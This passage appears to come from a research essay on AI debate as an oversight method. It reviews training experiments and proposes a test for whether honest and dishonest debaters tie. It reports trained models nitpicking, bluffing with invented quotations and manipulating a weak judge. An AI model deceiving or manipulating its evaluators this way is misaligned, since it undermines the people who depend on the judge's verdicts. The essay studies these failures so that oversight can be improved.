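Another experiment prompted Alice to answer wrongly. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak. If wrong answers had tied with right ones on many problems, the reward would not have favored correcting them on those problems. This is the best evidence against widespread ties in this game, but it is not conclusive, because a neural network does not learn each problem separately. A habit of answering correctly could spread from problems where it increased the reward to problems where it made no difference.

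Bob behaved less honestly. Kenton and colleagues prompted him either to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, and under both prompts he learned to nitpick ambiguities in the wording of the problem. Nitpicking seldom won a majority of votes but sometimes won a few. If a concession earns 0 and a nitpick occasionally wins one vote out of eight, worth 0.125, nitpicking weakly dominates conceding. The theory of lost positions predicts this outcome. The two strategies were not exactly tied, since training would not then have pushed Bob away from the honest prompt.

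The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and brought her accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge. Some of Bob's dishonest criticism had evidently worked only because the debate ended too early. But Alice's replies also became more manipulative, with capital letters and accusations against Bob.

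A critic who can recognise an error may still be unable to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob, the critic, for classifying Alice's answers correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too reluctant to change its verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers. Bob's difficulty in persuading the judge suggests that this advantage may not be enough.

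This game also could not test every kind of honesty. Alice's prompt told her that every problem had a solution, and she was penalised for omitting a final answer, so she could not gain by admitting ignorance. The judge was supposed to consider only whether the final answer was correct, so a candid solution and an evasive one with the same correct answer should have earned the same reward, unless the evasive one made the judge doubt the answer.

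### A training run that barely moved the debater

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained small Llama models to play prover–estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. They conclude that the debaters converged to degenerate strategies, but their measurements suggest that the prover hardly learned anything. Its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. In the main experiment, they ran at most 100 rounds of training and updated the prover only every fifth round.

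The estimator did little better, with accuracy staying around 60% and probabilities near 50% at every stage of the sample debate. Guan and Hou also trained it directly on verdicts from a stronger AI model, not on its winnings in the game. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow and the rewards were noisy. These results are evidence that the protocol is hard to train, but they cannot show which of several tied strategies training would select, because the prover stayed close to its starting point.

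### A test designed to find ties

None of these experiments directly measures whether an honest and a dishonest strategy tie on a particular question. The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | Who chose the answers? | Did training reward winning? | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Researchers fixed the honest side; the liar picked a false digit | No, a search program chose the moves | Win rates by speaking order, and successful lies by digit |
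| Arnesen and colleagues | Researchers | Yes | Average accuracy of the judge |
| Carro and colleagues | Researchers | No | Average accuracy for each kind of judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | Alice, while Bob had to oppose her | Yes | Average accuracy and reward |
| *When Debate Fails* | A base model or a random draw | Yes, but the prover barely changed | Averages during training |

Kenton and colleagues had the model attempt the same problem several times, but they pooled the attempts. They note that pooling overstates their statistical confidence and that a proper analysis would first group the results by question.

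A direct test would start with questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge does not. One control should ask how a coin landed when the judge never sees it, and honest and dishonest debaters should tie on this question if the judge guesses at random. Another control should be a question that one verified quotation settles, on which they should not tie.

For each question, the researchers would train a dishonest debater to win with any false answer, retrain the honest debater against it, and repeat until neither improves. They would then need to test the best lie in new debates, because it may have scored best during the search by luck. Suppose they try 100 lies, each with a 30% chance of winning any given debate, and test each lie in 20 debates. There is an 82% chance that at least one lie will win 11 or more of its debates and look as good as the truth.

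Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 debates per question, or 38,500 verdicts for 100 questions. That is feasible with AI judges. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, but only 507 from people. A study with human judges could instead hold two debates on each question and check whether lies win both debates more often than the average win rate predicts. Each verdict should come from a new debate, because repeated votes on one transcript show only how uncertain the judge is about that transcript.

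Each pair of debaters should meet in both speaking orders. If the dishonest debater wins 90% of the time when speaking last and 10% when speaking first, the two debaters tie on average because of last-mover advantage. If the dishonest debater wins half the time in either order, they probably tie because the judge cannot distinguish the lie from the truth.

A lie that ties with one honest debater may still not be optimal. To find out, researchers would freeze the liar and train new opponents solely to beat it. If any of them holds the liar's win rate below half, the lie does not guarantee the value of the game. If none does, the tie becomes more credible, though a stronger opponent might still exist.

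Evasion should be tested separately by comparing debaters who give the same true answer but differ in how candidly they defend it. People who have read the hidden story could grade the debaters' candour without affecting the reward. Both debaters should also face trained liars, because evasion is most likely to be a disadvantage against them.

In the last stage, the debaters would choose their own answers, and could answer that nobody can show which answer is right. The researchers would train several starting models under the same rewards, for example one that is usually candid, one that often hedges and one that tells a particular subtle lie. They would repeat each run with different random seeds. If the trained models tie with each other on average and no newly trained opponent can beat any of them, but they differ in honesty, they have learned different tied strategies. If runs from the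 same starting model also end up differing in honesty, chance partly determines which strategy a model learns.

Slow learning could produce the same differences, so the researchers should compare questions within each run. If ties are the cause, the starting models' habits should persist on questions where the earlier measurements found a tie and fade on questions where honesty had a clear advantage. If the habits persist equally on both, the training was probably too short or too weak to show which strategy earns more reward.
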